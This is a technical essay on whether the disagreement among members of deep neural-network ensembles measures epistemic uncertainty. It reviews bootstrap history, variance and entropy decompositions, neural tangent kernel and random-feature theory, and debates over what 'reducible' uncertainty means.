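# Does disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble measure epistemic uncertainty?

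## What a deep ensemble is and what its disagreement is meant to measure

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that have the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. For a given input, the ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, which is usually more accurate than the prediction of a single network. The members' disagreement is the spread of their predictions at that input, and people treat it as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

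That use relies on a stronger claim, that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. If this is true, disagreement shows where more data would help. It can also help a reinforcement-learning system avoid plans that rely on a badly fitted dynamics model (a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and action). But if the claim is false, all the networks in an ensemble can agree on an answer that the data don't support.

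### Where the differences between members come from

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, called the initialization. The training algorithm then goes through the examples in small batches, in random order, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Many different settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, and which one a run reaches depends on the initialization and the order of the batches. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different functions. Training pushes both functions to roughly match the training examples, but nothing forces them to agree on inputs far from those examples.

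Bootstrap resampling changes the dataset each member trains on, unlike varying the initialization or data order. Each member gets its own dataset, as large as the original and drawn from it with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. With $N$ examples, the chance that a particular one is included is $1-(1-1/N)^N$, which is about 0.632 when $N$ is large, so each member trains on roughly 63% of the distinct examples.

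Resampling the training data imitates repeating the study with newly collected data, so the spread it produces reflects how much the prediction depends on which examples were collected. Changing only the seed shows how much the prediction depends on randomness in training. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call this procedural uncertainty and point out that it is present even with infinite data. A plainer name is training variance. Data variance, by contrast, is how much the seed-averaged prediction would change from one dataset to another of the same size.

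### From the bootstrap to deep ensembles

The practice of refitting a model many times to see how much the answer changes comes from statistics. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, considered a statistician who has only one sample and wants to know how much an estimate would vary across samples. The statistician treats the sample as if it were the population, draws $n$ points at random with replacement from the $n$ observed points, and recomputes the estimate on the new set. After many repetitions, the spread of the recomputed estimates approximates the spread across real new samples. In one test, Efron drew 13 points from a normal distribution and used the bootstrap to estimate the typical error of the sample median. Over 200 trials, the bootstrap estimates averaged about 6% above the true value, though individual estimates varied widely.

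In the early 1990s, Paass trained 30 small neural networks for *Assessing and Improving Neural Network Predictions by the Bootstrap Algorithm*, each on its own resample of 100 examples and from its own random weights. The task was a noisy logic problem with eight binary inputs, and Paass knew the right answer for all 256 possible inputs. For the smallest networks, the middle half of the predictions spanned 0.13 on average at training inputs and 0.29 at other inputs. The central 80% of their predictions contained the true value in 77% of cases, compared with 70% for networks larger than the problem needed.

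These networks differed in their starting weights as well as in their data. Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared several ways of putting error bars on a network's predictions and found that bootstrap methods worked best, partly because they captured the variability due to the choice of starting weights.

In the same year, *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced a second use for the bootstrap, which was to average the refitted models to get a better prediction. Breiman named the procedure bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". It helps when a small change in the data causes a large change in the fitted model, and Breiman counted neural networks among such unstable methods. But resampling can also reduce accuracy, because every member loses over a third of the distinct examples, and for deep networks this loss outweighs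 the benefit. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) tested ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and reported 80.7% accuracy from random initialization alone against 78.4% from resampling alone.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the deep ensemble in its present form, as a tool for estimating uncertainty.

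1. Let each network output a probability distribution. For classification that means a probability for every class; for regression, a mean and a variance.
2. Train it with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed outcome.
3. Train $M$ such networks independently, five by default, each on the entire dataset, with its own random initialization and its own shuffling of the examples.
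4. Average the predicted distributions with equal weights.

The original recipe also had an optional step that added slightly perturbed copies of the training inputs. It helped on only some datasets, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) leaves it out of its definition.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues dropped resampling because it made their results worse. That is a good reason if the aim is good predictions, but a weaker one if the aim is to interpret the spread, since resampling tied the spread to Efron's argument about new samples. The remaining variation came from the seed, and their intuition was that averaging over several models that are all consistent with the training data captures uncertainty about the model. They presented the method as a non-Bayesian one that works well in practice.

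### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a coin is sealed in a box, and we want to predict whether its next toss will come up heads. If the coin is fair, the probability is one half, and studying the coin won't improve the prediction. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome itself. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances, the probability of heads is still one half, but one look at the coin would reveal how it will land. This uncertainty is entirely epistemic. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives a much-cited definition of epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes that definition.

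A single probability of one half cannot separate the two coins. A collection of models can, at least in principle, and Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the two standard ways of doing the bookkeeping. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the outcome and $\theta$ for the weights of one model in the collection. For regression the split comes from the law of total variance:

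$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average of the noise variances that the members predict. The epistemic term is their disagreement, measured as the variance of their mean predictions. If one member forecasts 18 degrees and another 22, each with a noise variance of 1, the aleatoric term is 1, the epistemic term is 4 and the total variance is 5. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' formula for the variance of an ensemble's prediction is a rearrangement of this sum.

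For classification the usual measure is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and greatest when all classes are equally likely. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Taking the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total and the average entropy of the separate predictions as the aleatoric part leaves a difference:

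$$\underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

This difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It is the amount by which uncertainty about the outcome would shrink, on average, if someone revealed which model was the right one. Take two ensembles of two members each, on a problem with two classes:

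| Probabilities the members give to class A | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The two ensembles have the same averaged prediction. In the upper row, each member is fairly sure but they contradict each other, so more than half of the total uncertainty counts as epistemic. In the lower row, both members give each outcome a probability of one half, so they don't disagree.

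Other measures of disagreement are closely related to these. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) applies the variance split to the probability of each class separately. For the upper row, this gives a total of 0.25, of which 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined disagreement as the summed Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) of each member's prediction from the average. Expanding the logarithms shows that this sum is $M$ times the mutual information.

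Both splits are identities that hold for any collection of models, including bad ones, so calling the second term "epistemic" needs a separate justification. The Brier score of a prediction is its squared distance from the outcome, summed over the classes, and lower is better. McAfee and Barnes (2025) observe in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that the variance of the members' probabilities, summed in the same way, exactly equals the members' mean score minus the score of their averaged prediction. In the upper row the members score 0.02 and 1.62, whichever class turns out to be correct, for a mean of 0.82. The averaged prediction scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the disagreement, 0.16 for each of the two classes, and it does not reflect the remaining 0.50. If every member makes the same mistake, averaging gains nothing and the disagreement is zero, however large the mistake.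 Statisticians call such shared error "bias", and Jiménez and colleagues count it as a part of epistemic uncertainty that the disagreement leaves out.

### Why a Bayesian would want posterior samples

Bayesian statistics gives the members' disagreement a meaning. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each possible function is before any data arrive. The data then raise the probability of functions that fit them and lower that of the rest, producing the posterior. Nearly all the functions that keep substantial probability give the same answer where examples are plentiful, but where there are none, their answers vary about as much as the prior and the distant data allow.

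If the members were random draws from the posterior, their disagreement at an input would estimate the posterior's uncertainty there. The estimate would be rough with five draws and better with fifty, though it would still be only as good as the prior and the family of functions behind it. Depeweg and colleagues derived their decompositions for this setting, with $\theta$ drawn from an approximate posterior. They also showed that the mutual information at an input equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights from observing the outcome there, which is why people who collect data care about it.

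Ordinary training searches for weights that fit the data well, usually with a penalty on large weights that acts as a prior, and stops near a local peak of the posterior. As McAfee and Barnes explain, a deep ensemble is therefore a collection of peaks, and it would not converge to the posterior however many members were added. Researchers still disagree about whether to call the method Bayesian. Its defenders can argue that peaks from many regions may represent the posterior better than a careful description of one region, and deep ensembles often beat simpler Bayesian approximations in practice.

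Resampling has a firmer link to the posterior, at least for small models. Jain and Bates fitted a two-parameter logistic regression, once by drawing 100 samples from the exact posterior and once by refitting on 100 bootstrapped datasets. The curves and the epistemic uncertainty computed from them looked very similar under both methods. This result supports bootstrapping, the method from which deep ensembles developed, but deep ensembles are very different from the model tested because their members have millions of weights and all train on identical data.

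### Three tests

The definitions imply three requirements that experiments can check. If disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, it should fall when relevant data are added, be higher where data are missing, and match the real uncertainty in size.

In the simplest case, where the model family contains the truth and some regularity conditions hold, Jain and Bates prove that mutual information shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. Doubling the data therefore halves it. McAfee and Barnes trained three deep ensembles of 100 networks each to predict the phase of El Niño in climate simulations, using data from 1850 up to 1949, 2024 or 2098. They tested all three on the years before 1950, and disagreement fell as the training period grew.

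A good measure of epistemic uncertainty responds to what the data leave undetermined, which depends on more than the number of nearby examples. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to a curve with 750 examples in three clumps, and the epistemic term rose in the gaps between the clumps, as it should. In a simulated river where the current carries a boat toward a waterfall, the term was highest near the edge, although the data were scarcest in another corner. Going over the waterfall sends the boat back to the start, and that abrupt jump takes more data to learn.

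For deep ensembles, the early evidence on this point was encouraging but partly indirect. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose, as it should, but that entropy includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their evidence on disagreement itself consisted of example images, in which the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed on shapes unlike any digit. McAfee and Barnes tested disagreement directly. It rose along with the prediction error in simulated years with a warmer climate than the training period, while the members' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable.

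The size of the disagreement is the hardest to check. If the members' forecasts at an input have a standard deviation of two degrees, their average should typically miss the true mean by about two degrees. Paass could make this kind of check because the true values were known. Real data provide only noisy observations, which also contain aleatoric uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks without a noise term to predict the release years of songs, and built intervals from the spread of the predictions alone. Intervals that should have held 80% of the observations held 20%, so the spread was far too small to serve as a complete error bar. The experiment can't show whether the spread was also too small for the epistemic part alone, because nobody knows how much of the scatter in release years was noise.

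A measure of uncertainty can rank inputs correctly and still give values that are too large or too small. Dividing every disagreement by ten, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged. It would also leave the results of most benchmarks for spotting unfamiliar inputs unchanged. These benchmarks score a measure by how often it ranks an unfamiliar input above a familiar one, and Jain and Bates note that such scores depend only on the ordering. The ordering is also enough for choosing the next hundred images to label. But a planner that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected reward would subtract only a tenth of what it should after the same division, and would pick risky plans that a correctly scaled penalty rules out.

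## Theory for linear models and very wide networks

For linear models and infinitely wide neural networks, an ensemble's disagreement has an exact formula, so it can be compared directly with the variance of a Bayesian posterior. In the simplest linear case, the disagreement ranks inputs correctly, but its size can be almost anything because it depends on a training setting. In networks of finite width, the ranking can also be wrong.

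### A linear model with more weights than data

A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results, so $f(x)=x^\top w$. If the model has more weights than training points, many settings of the weights fit every label exactly. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, ends at one of these settings, and the starting weights determine which.

Take a model with two weights and one training point, with input $(1,0)$ and label 3. The prediction at that input is $w_1$, so the error doesn't depend on $w_2$. Training moves $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value. At the query $(0.6,0.8)$, a trained member therefore predicts $0.6\times 3+0.8\,w_2$. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance of the members' predictions is $0.8^2\alpha^2=0.64\,\alpha^2$.

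Suppose a Bayesian has a prior under which each weight is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If the label is free of noise, observing it fixes $w_1$ at 3 and leaves the distribution of $w_2$ unchanged, so the posterior variance of the prediction at the query is $0.64\,\tau^2$.

The two formulas look alike, but $\tau$ describes how large the true weights are likely to be, while $\alpha$ is a setting that engineers usually choose to make training run smoothly. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, the ensemble's variance is 0.0064 and the posterior variance is 0.64, so the ensemble's variance is 100 times too small. With $\alpha=10$, it would be 100 times too large.

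Young proves the general version. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the part of the starting weights at right angles to all the training inputs never changes. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ the labels and $w_0$ the starting weights. Training ends at

$$w_\infty = P\,w_0 + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y,\qquad P=I-X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}X.$$

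The matrix $P$ keeps the part of a vector that the training inputs leave unconstrained. The second term of $w_\infty$ is the same for every member, so all the disagreement comes from $Pw_0$:

$$\text{ensemble variance at }x=\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2,\qquad \text{posterior variance at }x=\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2.$$

The ratio between them is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ at every query, so the ensemble and the posterior rank queries in the same order. The ensemble's disagreement is zero at the training inputs, grows in directions that the data don't cover, and falls when new data cover them. Only the size of the disagreement is wrong, and a single multiplier would correct it everywhere. Finding that multiplier requires knowing $\tau$, which can't be determined from the ensemble's spread.

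Young checked the formula in simulations with 60 weights, 20 training points and ensembles of 256 members. The largest starting scale was about 300 times the smallest, and the measured variance had a median relative error of 1.9% against the formula. It agreed with the Bayesian variance only where $\alpha$ happened to equal $\tau$. (At that setting each member is an exact posterior sample, which is the idea behind randomized prior functions.)

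In the two-weight example, shuffling the training examples adds no disagreement, because in a linear model trained to a perfect fit, every order leads from the same start to the same final weights. Bootstrap resampling doesn't make members disagree about $w_2$ either, because a resampled dataset contains only inputs from the original one. If all members of a bootstrap ensemble started with $w_2=0$, they would all predict 1.8 at the query, although no observation bears on $w_2$. A penalty on large weights has much the same effect, because with enough training it pulls $w_2$ towards zero in every member.

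### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, but a very wide network behaves almost as if it were. It has so many weights that each needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and over such short distances the output changes nearly in proportion to the weights. The theory of this regime describes training with a function called the neural tangent kernel:

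$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

Here $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much the output at $x$ would change for a small change in each weight. When $\Theta(x,x')$ is large, a training step that corrects the prediction at $x'$ also changes the prediction at $x$ a lot. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) reviews the central result that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, as the width goes to infinity, $\Theta$ becomes identical for all seeds and stays constant during training.

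The members then differ only in the function $f_0$ that each one computes before training. In the infinite-width limit, $f_0$ is a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A second kernel, $K(x,x')$, gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After training to convergence on squared error, a member computes

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

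Training corrects the starting function's errors at the training inputs and spreads those corrections to other inputs according to $\Theta$. The labels contribute the same amount to every member, so members differ only in the remainder of the starting function, $f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)$, which corresponds to $0.8\,w_2$ in the two-weight example.

This remainder has the covariance of a Bayesian posterior only if $K$ and $\Theta$ are multiples of each other, and in general they are not. A Bayesian whose prior has covariance $K$ would also use $K$ to determine how an observation at one input changes the prediction at another, whereas gradient descent uses $\Theta$. The members of a plain wide ensemble are therefore not posterior samples, even with infinite width and unlimited members.

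To illustrate the size of the mismatch with made-up numbers, suppose there is one training input $x_1$ and one query $x$. Suppose also that $K$ is 1 at each input and 0.5 between them, while $\Theta$ is 2 at each input and 0.6 between them. Training then moves the prediction at $x$ by $0.6/2=0.3$ times the correction at $x_1$.

| Quantity at the query | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with prior covariance $K$ | $1-0.5^2/1$ | 0.75 |
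| Plain ensemble | $1-2(0.3)(0.5)+0.3^2$ | 0.79 |
| Posterior with prior covariance $\Theta$ | $2-0.6^2/2$ | 1.82 |

He and colleagues prove that the three variances always come in this order, though some can be equal. Whether the ensemble is too confident therefore depends on the prior it is compared with. They compare it with the posterior for $\Theta$, whose mean equals the ensemble's average prediction. The plain ensemble is too confident by that standard.

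Their correction adds the missing variance to each member. The weights in a network's last layer contribute exactly $K$ to the tangent kernel $\Theta$, so the earlier layers contribute $\Theta-K$. Each member gets a fixed random function with covariance $\Theta-K$, built from the gradients with respect to the earlier layers' weights and added to its output during both training and prediction. The member's starting function then has covariance $\Theta$, which matches the tangent kernel, so in the infinite-width limit each trained member is an exact posterior sample.

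The correction also worked in finite networks, though its practical benefits varied. On a one-dimensional curve with 20 training points in two clusters, corrected ensembles of networks 512 units wide reproduced the exact posterior variance, while plain ensembles were overconfident away from the clusters. On flight delays ordered by date, corrected ensembles did slightly worse than plain ones on flights soon after the training period and better on later ones. On handwritten digits mixed with images of letters, they made over 15% fewer errors than plain ones among predictions with at least 60% confidence. On photographs mixed with images of house numbers, there was no clear difference.

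For classification, He and colleagues also had to choose the scale of the random functions relative to the labels, and this choice could improve performance on familiar inputs at the expense of unfamiliar ones, or the reverse. This is the same problem as choosing $\alpha$ to match $\tau$. The correction makes the spread vary across inputs in the right way, but the user still has to set its overall size.

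### Disagreement that does not depend on the labels

The formula for $f_\infty$ implies that the labels $y$ do not affect the disagreement among infinitely wide members. The same conclusion also follows from a recent result on random network distillation, a low-compute method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The method trains one network, without labels, to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the training inputs, and uses its copying error at a new input to measure novelty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that at infinite width, half the mean squared copying error over $k$ outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble of $k+1$ networks.

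At infinite width, disagreement measures how poorly the training inputs cover a given input, as defined by the two kernels. It doesn't depend on how complicated the observed outcomes were. In Depeweg and colleagues' simulated river, for example, the members of an infinitely wide ensemble trained on squared error would disagree by the same amount at the edge of the waterfall whether the boat fell or floated on smoothly, given the same training inputs. A Gaussian-process posterior with a fixed kernel and a fixed noise level has the same limitation.

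The variance measured from a small ensemble is imprecise. In Zanger and colleagues' theorem, it follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is one less than the number of members, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/k}$ times its mean. At a single input, the typical error is about 71% of the true ensemble variance with five members and about 20% with fifty. This error is in addition to any gap between the true ensemble variance and the posterior variance.

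### Finite width adds a second source of disagreement

In a network of finite width, the tangent kernel varies a little from seed to seed. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates the effect of this variation from that of the starting function. One part of the disagreement comes from the starting function alone and remains at infinite width. Another part comes from the kernel alone, so members disagree slightly even if they all start from the zero function. This kernel part depends on the labels, because the kernel determines how the labels affect predictions at other inputs. It shrinks in proportion to 1/width, as do the terms in which both sources interact.

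The two parts respond to different kinds of unfamiliarity. Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 small networks on points arranged in a star on a plane. The disagreement from the starting functions rose with a query's distance from the training points, while the disagreement from the kernels depended on the angle between the query and those points.

They then isolated each source in ordinary trained networks. Subtracting each member's starting function from its output leaves only the kernel noise. To keep only the noise from the starting functions, they trained all members from one shared set of weights and gave each a different fixed random function in place of the shared starting function. They scored each ensemble by how often its disagreement ranked an unfamiliar input above a familiar one (guessing scores 0.5). For networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing,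 the results were:

| Source of disagreement | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting functions only | 0.988 |
| Both (ordinary ensemble) | 0.974 |
| Kernels only | 0.924 |

The result was reversed for a much larger image network, a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Removing the starting functions improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets, though not on CIFAR-100, where the scores were 0.831 and 0.830. Kobayashi and colleagues don't claim that their theory's assumptions hold for that network, but the starting functions, which produce all of the disagreement at infinite width, were the less useful component there. The differences in score also show that the source of the randomness affects how the ensemble ranks inputs, as well as how much its members disagree.

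### Disagreement as the effect of a wider model

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies the kernel part on its own, using random feature models. These are networks whose first layer stays at its random initial values while only the output weights are trained. The output weights start from zero, so the members have no random starting functions. They differ because each has its own random features.

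Suppose each member has more features than there are training points. Dern and colleagues prove that the average prediction of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. The ensemble's variance at an input is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that single model's. It measures how much a member's prediction would change if the member had infinitely many features and were trained on the same data.

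This can still coincide with Bayesian uncertainty. If the features follow a joint normal distribution, the variance at $x$ is

$$r^2(x)\,\frac{y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}y}{D-N-1},$$

where $K$ is the covariance of the features and $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior covariance $K$. Only $r^2(x)$ changes from one query to another, so the ranking is again correct. The size is not. In most of their one-dimensional simulations, Dern and colleagues used 6 training points and 200 features, for which the denominator is 193. With 400 features it would be 393, so disagreement would fall by half without any new data.

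The labels in the numerator do supply some information about the scale of the prior. A Bayesian who didn't know that scale could estimate it from the labels by maximum likelihood, which would multiply the posterior variance by $y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}y/N$. The ensemble's variance is $N/(D-N-1)$ times that Bayesian's variance, or about 3% of it with 6 points and 200 features.

Real network features are not jointly normal, and then the ranking can fail as well. Dern and colleagues give an example in which each member has one random feature and is trained on the same single point, where the feature's strength is proportional to 3 or 4 with equal probability. A member with the weaker feature needs a larger output weight to fit the label, which amplifies the feature's values at other inputs. The example has two queries with the same posterior variance. Only members with the weaker feature deviate from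 the infinitely wide model's prediction at the first query, and only members with the stronger feature deviate at the second. The disagreement is therefore $16/9$, or about 1.8, times as large at the first query.

In simulations with rectified linear units, a common type of feature that outputs zero for negative values, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance had clearly different shapes across the input range. Dern and colleagues conclude that ensemble variance does not in general correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than their formula implies. The factor $r^2(x)$ remains in the general case, so the ensemble variance still vanishes wherever the posterior variance does, including at the training inputs. Between those points, however, it cannot in general be read as a rescaled posterior variance.

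Dern and colleagues tested the theory on fully trained networks, using 12,000 records of California house prices, and the results supported it only in part. Ensembles predicted about as well as single networks with the same total number of weights. But two large ensembles trained from different seeds made more similar errors than two large single networks did, and the theory predicts no such difference. They suspect that large single networks are less stable to train, but they did not investigate further.

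### Networks that learn features

All the formulas above assume that the hidden layers hardly change during training. In most networks that people use, the hidden layers change a great deal and come to respond to patterns that help with the task, a process called feature learning. He et al. list the absence of feature learning as a limitation of their analysis, and Zanger et al. leave finite networks that learn features as an open question.

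Scaling the output differently preserves feature learning as the width goes to infinity. Before training, a network's output is a sum of random positive and negative terms, one for each unit in the last hidden layer. With 10,000 units and terms of size about 1, the sum typically has a magnitude of about 100. The tangent-kernel scaling divides this sum by the square root of the width, which is also 100, leaving a random output of about 1. The feature-learning scaling divides it by the width, leaving about 0.01. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that, for a network with one hidden layer, the starting function becomes exactly zero in this limit. This removes the source of all the disagreement in the tangent-kernel limit.

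The remaining disagreement also disappears as the width grows. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate that under the feature-learning scaling, the variance of predictions across initializations falls in proportion to 1/width, and that stronger feature learning can reduce it further. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that raw class scores varied less when the networks were wider or learned features more strongly. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) also reports variance inversely related to width.

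For the same dataset, infinitely wide members therefore still disagree under the tangent-kernel scaling wherever the data do not determine the function, but agree everywhere under the feature-learning scaling, even at inputs unlike any in the training data. The data leave the function equally undetermined in both cases, so disagreement must mismeasure epistemic uncertainty in at least one of the limits.

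A real network lies somewhere between these limits, and the theory gives only rough guidance about where. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the simple 1/width correction can describe small problems well, but that larger datasets and more realistic tasks appear to need further corrections. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* reports that the width at which a network starts to behave like an infinitely wide one also increases with training time. Most of the exact formulas describe training on squared error with very small steps, each computed on the whole dataset. They leave out the noise from data order, which can lead two networks with identical starting weights to learn different functions once training is no longer close to linear.

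## Theory of uncertainty on which trained members agree

The members of an ensemble can agree completely on an input even when the data don't determine the answer. Young constructs a small problem where this happens and the epistemic uncertainty has an exact value, so we can compare that value with the members' disagreement.

### Training data that carry no information about the question

The input $X$ is either 0 or 1, and a fair coin toss fixes a hidden bit $J$ before any data arrive. Each label is a new coin toss, independent of $J$, when $X=0$, and always equals $J$ when $X=1$. All the training examples have $X=0$, and the task is to predict the label at $X=1$.

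Training examples then provide no information about $J$, however many there are. The probability of a 1 at $X=1$ stays at one half, and the uncertainty stays at $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Someone who knew $J$ would predict the label with certainty, so the aleatoric term is zero and the mutual information between the label and $J$ is the full 0.693 nats. A single labelled example at $X=1$ would reveal $J$ and remove all the uncertainty. Without one, predicting the label is like guessing whether the sealed coin has two heads or two tails after seeing only tosses of other coins.

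To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, suppose the label at $X=1$ is now noisy, and is 1 with probability 0.1 if $J=0$ and 0.9 if $J=1$. The total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. More examples at $X=0$ don't change the epistemic part, but one observation at $X=1$ lowers it to 0.146. Young proves that after $k$ such observations it averages at most $0.6^k$ nats, which is 0.006 for $k=10$.

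The example is extreme because no training input lies at $X=1$. If even a small share of them did, more data from the same source would eventually reveal $J$, but this could take a very long time. If one input in 10,000 lies at $X=1$, a dataset of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no such input, and on average over 0.33 of the 0.368 nats remain.

### What "reducible" means

Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty as mutual information and define it as the part that more training data would remove. In the noiseless example, all 0.693 nats are epistemic according to the measure. According to the definition none of them are, because no amount of training data removes any. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, they must then be aleatoric, but the aleatoric term is zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition, and proposes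 three kinds instead:

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Nats in the noisy example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing | 0.325 |
| Epistemic, reducible by more of the same data | More examples at $X=0$ | 0 |
| Epistemic, reducible only by different data | Examples at $X=1$ | 0.368 |

One defence of the usual definition is that "reducible" was always meant to cover uncertainty that some possible data would remove, as a label at $X=1$ does, and not only uncertainty that more of the same data would remove. Young accepts that the measure and the definition coincide if there is no restriction on the data. But reducibility then depends on which data one is allowed to collect, and the three-way split makes that explicit. Young also argues that in practice researchers rely on the narrower meaning, more of the same data. They validate uncertainty estimates by showing that the estimates fall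 as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this fall built into its formula. The criticism doesn't apply to a system that can obtain a label at the input where uncertainty is highest, because it can get one at $X=1$ and remove the uncertainty.

Even a perfect estimator of mutual information can fail the validation test, because the test requires a fall and a new observation can cause a rise. Suppose $J$ and the label are independent fair bits, and an instrument shows only whether they are equal. The mutual information is zero before the reading and 0.693 nats after it, because $J$ then determines the label. The label is no harder to predict than before, but its uncertainty now counts as epistemic instead of aleatoric. Young found a smaller rise in a problem with two kinds of random curve that behave identically within the range of the data and differ outside it. Going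 from 2 to 32 training points raised the epistemic term just outside that range from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) had already defined reducibility as the expected fall in predictive uncertainty under a stated rule for collecting data. In the long run the rule stops mattering if the learner does exact Bayesian updating, its model family contains the truth, and the rule samples densely across all inputs. The two-region problem violates the last condition. The paper also shows that mutual information is only a model's own estimate of how far its uncertainty will eventually fall, and that this estimate can be far off when there is little data.

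Uncertainty that more data would not reduce can still shrink in a larger model. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) trained networks on a two-class problem with known probabilities and a curved boundary between the classes. With 20,000 examples, networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have reduced this excess, so it would usually be classed as noise, but it vanished in wider networks. Alamri et al. conclude that it makes no sense to call uncertainty reducible without saying what would reduce it: more data, a larger model or more computation.

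Researchers disagree about how to classify that excess. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects contradictory definitions. The error of an overly simple model is aleatoric under some of them, because infinite data would not remove it, and epistemic under others, because a better model would.

Even in the noiseless two-region problem, the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on how it is defined. The learner has narrowed the possibilities to two: the label is certainly 0 or certainly 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many models remain plausible. Mutual information fits the first definition. Alamri and colleagues calculate that it would be only 0.19 nats for a learner that has ruled out nothing and considers every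 probability between 0 and 1 equally plausible.

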